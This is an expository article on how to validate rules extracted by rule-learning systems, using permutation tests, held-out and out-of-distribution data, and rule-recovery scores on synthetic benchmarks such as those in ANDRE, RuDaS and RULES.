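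For a single rule picked in advance, a t-statistic beyond about ±2 is usually considered significant. When the data were shuffled, the best of the 16 million rules exceeded 5.56 in only 5% of searches. The best rule in the real data reached 8.6, which no shuffled search matched. The rules overlap so much that the search was equivalent to testing about 1.9 million independent rules, so a Bonferroni correction for all 16 million would have been too strict.

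The pattern was real but smaller than it first appeared. From 2005 to 2024, the 100 best four-statement rules all kept the same direction, but their average t-statistic was only 1.4. Selection probably explains part of the fall, and changes in the market may explain the rest. The researchers saw the effect of selection when they split their sample in half: the best rule in one half typically had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) about 40% lower in the other. A permutation test can therefore show that a search found a real pattern, but not how well the chosen rule will perform in future.

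### Permutation tests for neural rule learners

The shuffling procedure doesn't depend on how a program finds its rules. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) defines the test for any classification algorithm: shuffle the labels several times, run the algorithm on each shuffled copy, and compare its errors with those on the real data. For a neural rule learner, each run would involve:

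1. shuffling the training labels
2. training the network from the start with the same settings
3. rounding the weights, extracting the rules and applying the same filters
4. recording the best score among the rules that come out.

If the best rule from the real data beats the best rules from 99 shuffled runs, the p-value is 1/100. Each shuffled run must repeat every step that used the labels. For example, if a researcher chose a cut-off for the weights by looking at the results, each run has to choose its own cut-off in the same way.

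Liu and colleagues speed up their test with a shortcut that doesn't work for neural rule learners. Their program lists every rule body that covers enough samples. Shuffling the labels doesn't change which samples a body covers, so the program can make the list once and only recount the labels after each shuffle. A neural rule learner finds different rules when the labels change, so it has to be trained again after each shuffle. That is easy for a network that trains in a minute but may be impractical for one that takes days.

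The shuffling must also preserve any grouping in the data. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) tests whether small classifiers can extract information about protein pockets from a network's layers. It shuffles the labels only within each protein, so each protein keeps its share of positive labels, and then refits the whole pipeline. Shuffling across proteins would also have changed the pocket sizes, and the resulting threshold would have been too low. The same applies to rules learned from several hospitals' data, since the share of patients with a disease may differ between hospitals.

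*Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) applies a related test to rules read from learned weights. It checks how unusual a discovered patient group is against a distribution of false discoveries from 1,000 runs.

If the test uses the accuracy of the whole rule set as its score, a significant result shows only that the attributes carry some information about the label. In the made-up problem, the three true rules would make the result significant even if the rule set also contained the accidental rule. To judge individual rules, researchers need to score each one separately.

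### What a validation set corrects

The search didn't use the validation samples, so luck in the training labels doesn't carry over to them. If someone fixed a rule before looking at the validation set, the validation ratio is a fair estimate of how often the rule will be right on new samples of the same kind. In the made-up problem, validation exposed about 13 of the 20 worthless rules that were flawless on the training data.

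Testing on separate data also reduces the number of comparisons to correct for. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups of samples on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, searches one part of the data for groups, then uses the other part to test only the groups it found. It corrects for the number of groups tested, which is far smaller than the number searched.

The drawback of splitting the data is that it leaves fewer samples for both training and validation. The true rule's record of 4 out of 4 in validation was too short to confirm it, even before correcting for testing 20 or more rules. A larger validation set would help, because worthless rules would have more chances to fail. Of the 20 flawless rules, about five are still flawless after 16 validation samples, but the expected number falls to 0.8 after 50 and 0.03 after 100.

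Rules that rarely apply need even more data. After 16 validation samples, more than half of the flawless five-condition rules in the earlier table have not applied to any of them. These rules have been neither confirmed nor contradicted, so a system that drops only the rules that fail in validation would keep them all. A researcher can instead require each rule to apply to a minimum number of validation samples, though this also discards some true but rare rules.

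### Choosing rules on the validation set

Once someone uses the validation ratio to choose rules, the validation set becomes part of the search and the ratio is no longer a fair estimate. The five rules that make no errors on the training or validation set have a validation ratio of 100%, but they are right only half the time.

The same thing happens when researchers choose between whole rule sets. Suppose they train a network 20 times from different random starting weights, and each run produces a rule set that is right on 75% of new samples. They keep the one with the highest accuracy on 16 validation samples. If the runs make their mistakes independently, the winner's validation accuracy will be 93% on average, even though that rule set is no better than the other 19. With 1,000 validation samples, the average would be about 78%. Choosing a cut-off for the weights, a number of training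 rounds or a minimum satisfaction ratio can inflate accuracy in the same way.

This is why researchers also need a test set that they use only once. *DiSARM* (2026), a system that uses language models to look for surprising rules, uses 70% of each dataset to find rules, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. In early experiments, a large share of its top rules failed on the final test set, especially when the dataset was small. The developers therefore added a requirement that each rule have a positive association in the validation set that remains significant after correcting for the number of rules.

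Researchers can't create an unused test set by setting aside data they have already examined. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compares ways of choosing a model's settings on four image datasets. In one analysis, the researchers held out each dataset in turn, picked a method using the other three, and tested it on the one held out. They point out that this doesn't remove the influence that their earlier exposure to all four had on the investigation. The same problem applies to the public datasets on which many rule learners are tested. If a developer has adjusted a system for months until it does well on a mushroom dataset, a new random split of the same data won't be an independent test.

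### Samples unlike the training data

A random split gives the training, validation and test sets the same distribution. If x4 always matches x1 in the data, testing on any of these sets can't show that a rule wrongly uses x4 in place of x1. Checking whether a rule works elsewhere requires samples from a different distribution.

Kodavanti and colleagues did this with NeuroRule, their system for evolving rules that imitate a network. On three medical datasets, they trained only on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of the distribution. They then tested the network and the rules on held-out patients from the middle and on patients with at least one extreme measurement (the "tails"). The table gives average accuracies over ten runs when the middle made up 80% of the data.

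| Dataset | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, tails | Rules, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |

On breast cancer, the network made no mistakes on held-out patients from the middle of the distribution but was wrong on almost a quarter of those in the tails. An ordinary validation set, drawn from the middle, would not have revealed these errors.

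Kodavanti and colleagues also set the middle at 90% and 95%, for nine comparisons in total. The network was more accurate than the rules for patients in the middle in eight comparisons, but the rules were more accurate in the tails in seven. In six of the nine, choosing whichever was more accurate in the middle would have meant choosing the one that was less accurate in the tails.

Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles while the network fits details of its training data. That is possible, but the tails may instead suit short rules better. If extreme measurements usually mean cancer, for example, a single threshold would classify most of those patients correctly. When the middle made up 95% of the breast-cancer data, both the network and the rules were *more* accurate in the tails, so unfamiliar samples aren't always harder. The default could account for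 much of the rule set's accuracy, so to check whether a particular rule holds in the tails, we would need that rule's counts of applicable and satisfied samples there.

The rules' fidelity to the network can also be lower outside the training range. In the middle, the breast-cancer network was always right, so the rules agreed with it on 94.7% of patients. In the tails, the accuracies of the network and the rules differed by 15 percentage points, so the two agreed on at most 85% of patients.

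In a second experiment, which also rewarded brevity, Kodavanti and colleagues reported the rule set with the highest accuracy on patients from the middle in each run. They define this accuracy as accuracy on held-out test patients. If they used those same patients to choose the rule sets, the published figures for the middle are somewhat too high. The figures for the tails don't have this problem, because patients from the tails played no part in the choice.

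### Reading the two ratios together

Some drop from the training ratio to the validation ratio is normal, because the search favoured rules that were lucky in training. How much a drop says about a rule depends mostly on the number of applicable validation samples. Here are some hypothetical records:

| Training | Validation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 26 / 50 | The training record was mostly luck, or the two sets contain different kinds of samples. |
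| 10 / 10 | 3 / 4 | Almost nothing has changed. A rule that is right 95% of the time would fail at least once in four samples 19% of the time. |
| 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | The lack of a gap is weak evidence, because a coin toss would do this well in validation one time in four. |
| 900 / 1,000 | 268 / 300 | The rule is right about 89% of the time on samples like these. |

When each rule has only a few validation samples, pooling the rules can reveal a gap that most individual records don't show. In the validation set, the 20 flawless but worthless rules apply about twice each, or 40 times in total, and are right about 20 times. Their pooled ratio therefore falls from 100% in training to 50%, although about five of them still have perfect records. Many of these cases involve the same 16 samples, so the pooled ratio is less precise than one from 40 independent samples. It is still a useful warning about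 how the program searches, but it doesn't identify the bad rules. Researchers should calculate it before they remove any rules, because the pool has to include those that failed in validation.

It also helps to compare a rule's coverage in the training and validation sets. If a rule applies to 25% of training samples but only 5% of a large validation set, the two sets differ in the features the rule uses, and a change in its ratio may come from that difference rather than from the search. If both the ratio and the coverage stay the same, the remaining risk is a flaw that both sets share, and duplicate records are a common one. If the same patient appears in both sets, a rule that merely fits that patient will seem to have passed a test on new data.

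## Does success on a small synthetic dataset show that the right rules were found?

Validation and test data show whether a rule predicts well. With real data, nobody can check whether it is also the right rule, because nobody knows which rules produced the data. With synthetic data, researchers can check because they write the rules themselves. They generate samples that obey those rules, train a system on the samples and compare the rules it learns with the originals. *Rule recovery* means finding the original rules or logically equivalent ones.

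Cornelio and Thost (2019) argue in *RuDaS* for testing rule learners on synthetic data. Researchers who search a knowledge graph for rules usually judge those rules by their coverage and satisfaction ratios in the same graph, which is incomplete and may be skewed. For example, a rule that all chief executives are male might do well in many existing graphs, but it is false in general. Researchers who did know the right rules often worked with tiny problems, usually with fewer than 50 facts.

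### Comparing learned rules with the originals

The strictest test of recovery is an exact match, but it can reject correct answers. For the made-up problem, a system might return these rules:

- if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then positive
- if x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, then positive
- if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, then positive
- otherwise, negative

The third rule has an extra condition, but the rule set still labels all 1,024 possible inputs correctly, so it is logically equivalent to the original set. A computer can confirm this by checking every input.

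Rules about relationships can also have several correct versions. One standard task is to define odd numbers, and a system can solve it by returning either of two definitions. The first is that a number is odd if the number before it is not. The second is that 1 is odd, and that a number is odd if the number two below it is odd.

Equivalence is all or nothing, so a system that finds 19 of 20 rules fails just like one that finds none. Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026), in *What Comes Next and Why*, use a similarity score instead. In simplified form, it takes each learned rule, finds the original rule that matches it best, and calculates the share of the learned rule's conditions that also appear in the original. The average over all learned rules is the similarity of the learned set to the original set. Starting from the original rules instead gives the similarity in the other direction.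 Here are the scores for four possible answers to the made-up problem:

| Learned rules for "positive" | Equivalent to the original? | Learned to original | Original to learned | Accuracy on new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three true rules | yes | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The version above, with the extra condition | yes | 0.89 | 1 | 100% |
| Only "if x1 = 1" | no | 1 | 0.33 | 75% |
| The three true rules and the accidental rule | no | 0.75 | 1 | 94% |

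The rule "if x1 = 1" gets full marks in the first direction because its only condition appears in a true rule, but it loses marks in the second for what it leaves out. Adding the accidental rule on x4, x5 and x6 lowers the first score but not the second, because it doesn't remove anything true. Researchers therefore need to report both directions, though a rule set equivalent to the true one can still score below 1.

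### The same accuracy with and without the right rule

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) reports both accuracy and rule recovery. For each candidate condition in a rule, the ANDRE system learns the probabilities that the rule requires it, requires its opposite, or ignores it. The paper compares ANDRE with DFORL, a later version of the DFOL system that filters candidate rules by their satisfaction ratio.

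In their simplest synthetic task, a sample is positive if b1 is true and b9 is false. The system receives a number between 0 and 1 for each condition, and numbers above 0.5 count as true.

| Training samples | DFORL: training / test accuracy | DFORL recovered the rule? | ANDRE: training / test accuracy | ANDRE recovered the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% / 84% | no | 95% / 80% | no |
| 50 | 82% / 84% | no | 98% / 96% | yes |
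| 100 | 83% / 85% | yes | 95% / 96% | yes |
| 200 | 86% / 84% | yes | 96% / 96% | yes |

DFORL missed the rule with 20 samples and found it with 100, but its accuracy was about the same in both runs, so nobody could tell from accuracy which run had succeeded. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because the rule applies to only a quarter of samples, so always answering "negative" would be right 75% of the time.

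The labels contain no errors, so the correct rule should be right on every sample, not 85% of them. The accuracies must therefore describe the network with its fractional weights, while the recovery results describe the rules extracted from it.

Accuracy can even be higher when the right rules are missed than when they are found. In a harder task, a sample is positive if any of three rules applies. ANDRE recovered all three from 1,000 samples with a test accuracy of 90%. A rule set without the third rule would be right on 93% of samples, because the other two cover many of the cases it applies to. In another test, Sharifi and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in a dataset of 200 samples, and ANDRE recovered the rule with a test accuracy of 71%. With correct labels, two rules to find and only 50 samples, it reached 88% but did not recover the rules.

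Sharifi and colleagues never formally define "success" in these comparisons. They describe it as extracting the target program, which suggests an exact or equivalent match. But in a separate comparison on ten classic tasks, a system gets a tick if its program is 100% accurate. ANDRE gets all ten ticks, including one for defining "son", even though it learned the same false rule as DFOL, which labels every child a son.

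High accuracy on real data doesn't show that the rules are right either. For the data about places, ANDRE's correct rule, that X is in Y if X is in Z and Z is in Y, has a validation accuracy of 99.30%. A false rule, that X is in Y if both border the same place, scores 99.28%. Most pairs of places are not inside one another, so a rule can be right almost all the time without predicting that any place is in another. On a dataset about a university department, ANDRE's accuracy was 95.2%, but one of its rules for who advises whom requires the adviser to be both a person and a year of study, so it can never identify an adviser.

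Counts of applicable and satisfied samples don't establish whether the right rules were found either. Sharifi and colleagues generated 1,000 samples from four rules for "grandparent", and ANDRE recovered all four. Three were right every time they applied. The fourth, that a mother's mother is a grandparent, was right on 223 of the 225 training samples and 47 of the 49 validation samples where it applied. The paper doesn't explain the four failures. A filter that required rules to be right 100% of the time they applied would have rejected this true rule and accepted the accidental rule in the made-up problem.

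### Scoring consequences and scoring rules

Cornelio and Thost had already found a wide gap between accuracy and rule recovery in 2019. Their program generates random rules, some of which depend on the conclusions of others. It then generates facts that follow from the rules, deletes some and adds irrelevant ones. The researchers tested four learners: FOIL, a symbolic program from 1990; AMIE+, which searches knowledge graphs for frequent patterns; and two neural systems, Neural LP and the Neural Theorem Prover (NTP).

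They introduced two measures of success. The *H-score* compares what the rules imply:

(facts that both rule sets imply) / (facts that at least one of them implies).

The *R-score* compares the rules themselves. For each original rule, it finds the closest learned rule with the same kind of conclusion and checks how many parts match, after renaming the variables. These are averages over 120 datasets:

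| System | Accuracy | H-score | R-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| AMIE+ | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Neural LP | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| NTP | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

AMIE+ ranks last on accuracy but first on both other measures. As with the places, nearly all possible facts are false, so a system can be accurate by predicting very few facts.

The R-score is a lenient measure. No rule in these datasets has more than two conditions, and a learned rule with the right conclusion but two completely wrong conditions would score 1/3. None of the four averages is clearly above that. Extra false rules don't lower the R-score, because it only measures how well each original rule is matched. In the made-up problem, adding the accidental rule to the three true ones would leave the R-score at 1 but lower the H-score, because the accidental rule has false consequences.

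Cornelio and Thost also tried a toy problem about even numbers, on which FOIL and NTP both got a perfect H-score. On randomly generated data with no errors or missing facts, FOIL scored 0.41 and NTP scored 0.05. FOIL's score fell to 0.08 when the data had both errors and missing facts. The toy problem was leniently scored as well as small. Its original rule was that a number is even if the number two below it is, but a system could also get a perfect score with the same rule in reverse. All four systems are from 2017 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current learners, but they do show that a perfect result on one small task can be a poor predictor of performance on another.

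### When a shorter rule predicts just as well

Bauerschmidt and colleagues study sequences of events, such as purchases. Their system, RULES, learns rules like "if the customer bought a computer case 1–43 days ago and a processor 2–21 days ago, the next purchase is likely to be a motherboard or a power supply".

Each synthetic dataset uses 20 generated rules, with up to eight conditions each, and 128 kinds of event. Some events in the sequences follow the rules, and the rest are random. With whole-number delays of up to 64 steps, there are 266,240 possible conditions, so finding the right ones by luck is unlikely. RULES also returned no rules on ten datasets of purely random events, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply collect chance patterns.

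On data that contained rules, what RULES learned usually matched part of an original rule. It recovered the original rules less well, because it often replaced a long list of conditions with a shorter one and sometimes missed a rule altogether. Recovery depended mostly on how reliably a rule's conclusion followed its conditions, and adding more random events made little difference.

More training sequences improved both accuracy and recovery. As the vocabulary of event types grew, the learned rules matched the originals more closely but captured less of the full original set, and accuracy stayed about the same. Bauerschmidt and colleagues explain that a large vocabulary lets shorter rules predict well. If a condition requires a particular event within a window of ten steps, and there are 16 equally common events, the condition will be met by chance 48% of the time, so a rule needs more conditions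 to avoid false alarms. With 1,024 events, the figure is 1%, and a single condition may be enough. Training then does little to push the system toward the other seven conditions.

A shortened rule can predict well and still omit most of what the original rule required. This matters to anyone who reads the rules to learn how the data were generated.

The results may somewhat overstate how well RULES works. The researchers gave it the correct maximum delay and chose its settings partly by checking how well it recovered the rules in one version of the synthetic data. With real data, the true rules aren't known, so settings can't be chosen this way.

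### Two perfect scores

A task can also be too easy to distinguish one method from another. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extract rules from networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For each node, their method, AXSGC, finds a minimal set of features that determines the network's prediction. It then fits a decision tree to these sets and reads rules off the tree. They compare it with an earlier method, LogicXGNN.

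One of their datasets, BAShapes, is synthetic: a random graph with small house-shaped groups of nodes attached. The other three contain real papers.

| Dataset | AXSGC: fidelity | AXSGC: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

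On BAShapes, both methods reproduce every prediction, and LogicXGNN looks slightly better because it needs fewer rules. This result did not predict performance on Cora, where LogicXGNN is 12 points behind with four times as many rules.

Perfect fidelity on BAShapes doesn't show that the right rules were found either. Cavalcante and Rocha write that both methods "simply rediscover" the house shapes, but they don't score the rules against the shapes. AXSGC's most widely applicable rule assigns a node to the random part of the graph if the node has very many links and no neighbour has exactly two. This rule uses only link counts. It works on this graph, but someone could build another with the same link counts and no houses.

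AXSGC's higher fidelity on the real datasets also calls for caution, because some of it could come from how the rules' conditions are defined. Each condition tests whether a feature appears in the explanation of the network's prediction for a node. To apply a rule to a new node, someone must first run the network and explain its prediction, so the conditions may already reveal the class that the rule is supposed to predict.

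### What a generator can hide

Whoever writes the generator decides which mistakes can show up. Here are five common blind spots, each with a change that would expose it.

Sharifi and colleagues draw their training and validation sets from the same distribution. Suppose a generator for the made-up problem sets x1 to 1 in 98% of samples. The rules "if x2 = 1, then positive" and "if x3 = 1, then positive" would then be right on 99% of both sets, although they ignore x1. Their accuracy would fall to 75% on a test set where x1 is 1 in only half of samples.

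The grandparent data have six candidate conditions, each true or false, so only 64 combinations are possible. With about 800 training samples, practically every combination in the validation set also occurs in training, so a system that had only memorised the answers would do well. The generator can reserve some combinations for the test set, but it has to leave enough in training to learn from. In the made-up problem, if every sample with x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 were missing from training, the rule on x2 and x3 would not be needed to fit the training data, and it would be unfair to expect a system to find it.

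When two attributes always occur together, the data can't show which one a rule should use. If x4 is a copy of x1, the two true rules that mention x1 could each use x1, x4 or both. That gives nine rule sets that make the same predictions on every sample, and only one matches the original exactly. Real data can have the same problem. In data about relations between countries, ANDRE found a rule with one condition and a longer rule that added a condition about violent actions. Both were right in 2,250 of 2,813 training cases and 102 of 127 validation cases. The added condition never excluded a case, so the data can't show whether it belongs in the rule. A generator can break such links. If x4 differed from x1 in every test sample, rules that used x4 in place of x1 would be right only half the time.

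When a dataset has no noise, a system can safely discard any rule that fails once. If 5% of the labels were wrong, there would be a 40% chance of at least one error among the ten training samples to which the rule on x1 and x2 applies, and that error would make the system discard a true rule. Researchers can flip a growing share of labels until the system no longer recovers the rule. With 200 samples and a rule with two conditions, DFORL succeeded when 10% of labels were flipped and failed at 20%, while ANDRE succeeded at 25% and failed at 30%.

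The vocabulary given to a system can already contain the answer. In one of the ten classic tasks, the system has to define "predecessor", and the only candidate condition is "successor" with the two numbers swapped. It can require this condition, require its opposite or ignore it, so a random guess would be right one time in three. Adding irrelevant conditions makes the task harder, and removing a necessary one tests whether the system reports uncertainty when it lacks the information to decide. Without x3, for example, both labels are equally likely whenever x1 and x2 differ, so a system that still returned confident rules for those samples would be fitting noise.

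### What a small test can establish

Researchers who use small synthetic tasks can reply that such tasks are a necessary first test. Cavalcante and Rocha call BAShapes a "controlled sanity check", and it is useful as one because failure is informative. DFORL didn't recover a target of just two short rules from 1,000 correctly labelled samples, so it would be hard to trust its rules on similar data with more noise and no answer key. Researchers can also look for the cause when a system fails on a task this simple. When Sharifi and colleagues replaced ANDRE's versions of AND and OR with ordinary products, average accuracy fell from 92% to 76%.

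Success supports only the conclusion that the system can find rules of this form with this many samples, this much noise and these candidate conditions. That ability may not extend far beyond those settings. For example, on a dataset of bird species, the thresholded rules that Baugh and colleagues extracted from neural DNF networks worked well with up to 20 species but broke down with 200.

A single success is also weak evidence of how reliably a system recovers the rules at a given setting. Sharifi and colleagues report one result for each combination of task, sample size and noise level. If a system recovers the rules in one dataset out of one, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5%, compared with 74% for ten out of ten. Success at neighbouring sample sizes adds some support, but repeating the test with new rules and new samples would add more. Bauerschmidt and colleagues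 do this by averaging over ten rule sets for each setting.

The results on real data show that accuracy can depend heavily on whether the data follow rules of the expected kind. On the synthetic sequences, RULES predicted nearly as well as a transformer, a powerful but opaque network, and sometimes better with more noise. On real data, it predicted 97.6% of public holidays correctly, compared with 100% for the transformer. But on production logs from a steel plant, it was right only 34.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the transformer, so the rules missed most of what the transformer could predict.

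Researchers can narrow the gap between synthetic and real data by taking the attributes from a real dataset and generating only the labels. For example, they could label real patient records with a short rule of their own. The system would then have to handle real correlations, rare combinations and duplicate records, and researchers could still check its answer against the original rule. This would show whether the system can find a known rule among those patients' attributes, but not whether their actual diagnoses follow any rule that short.
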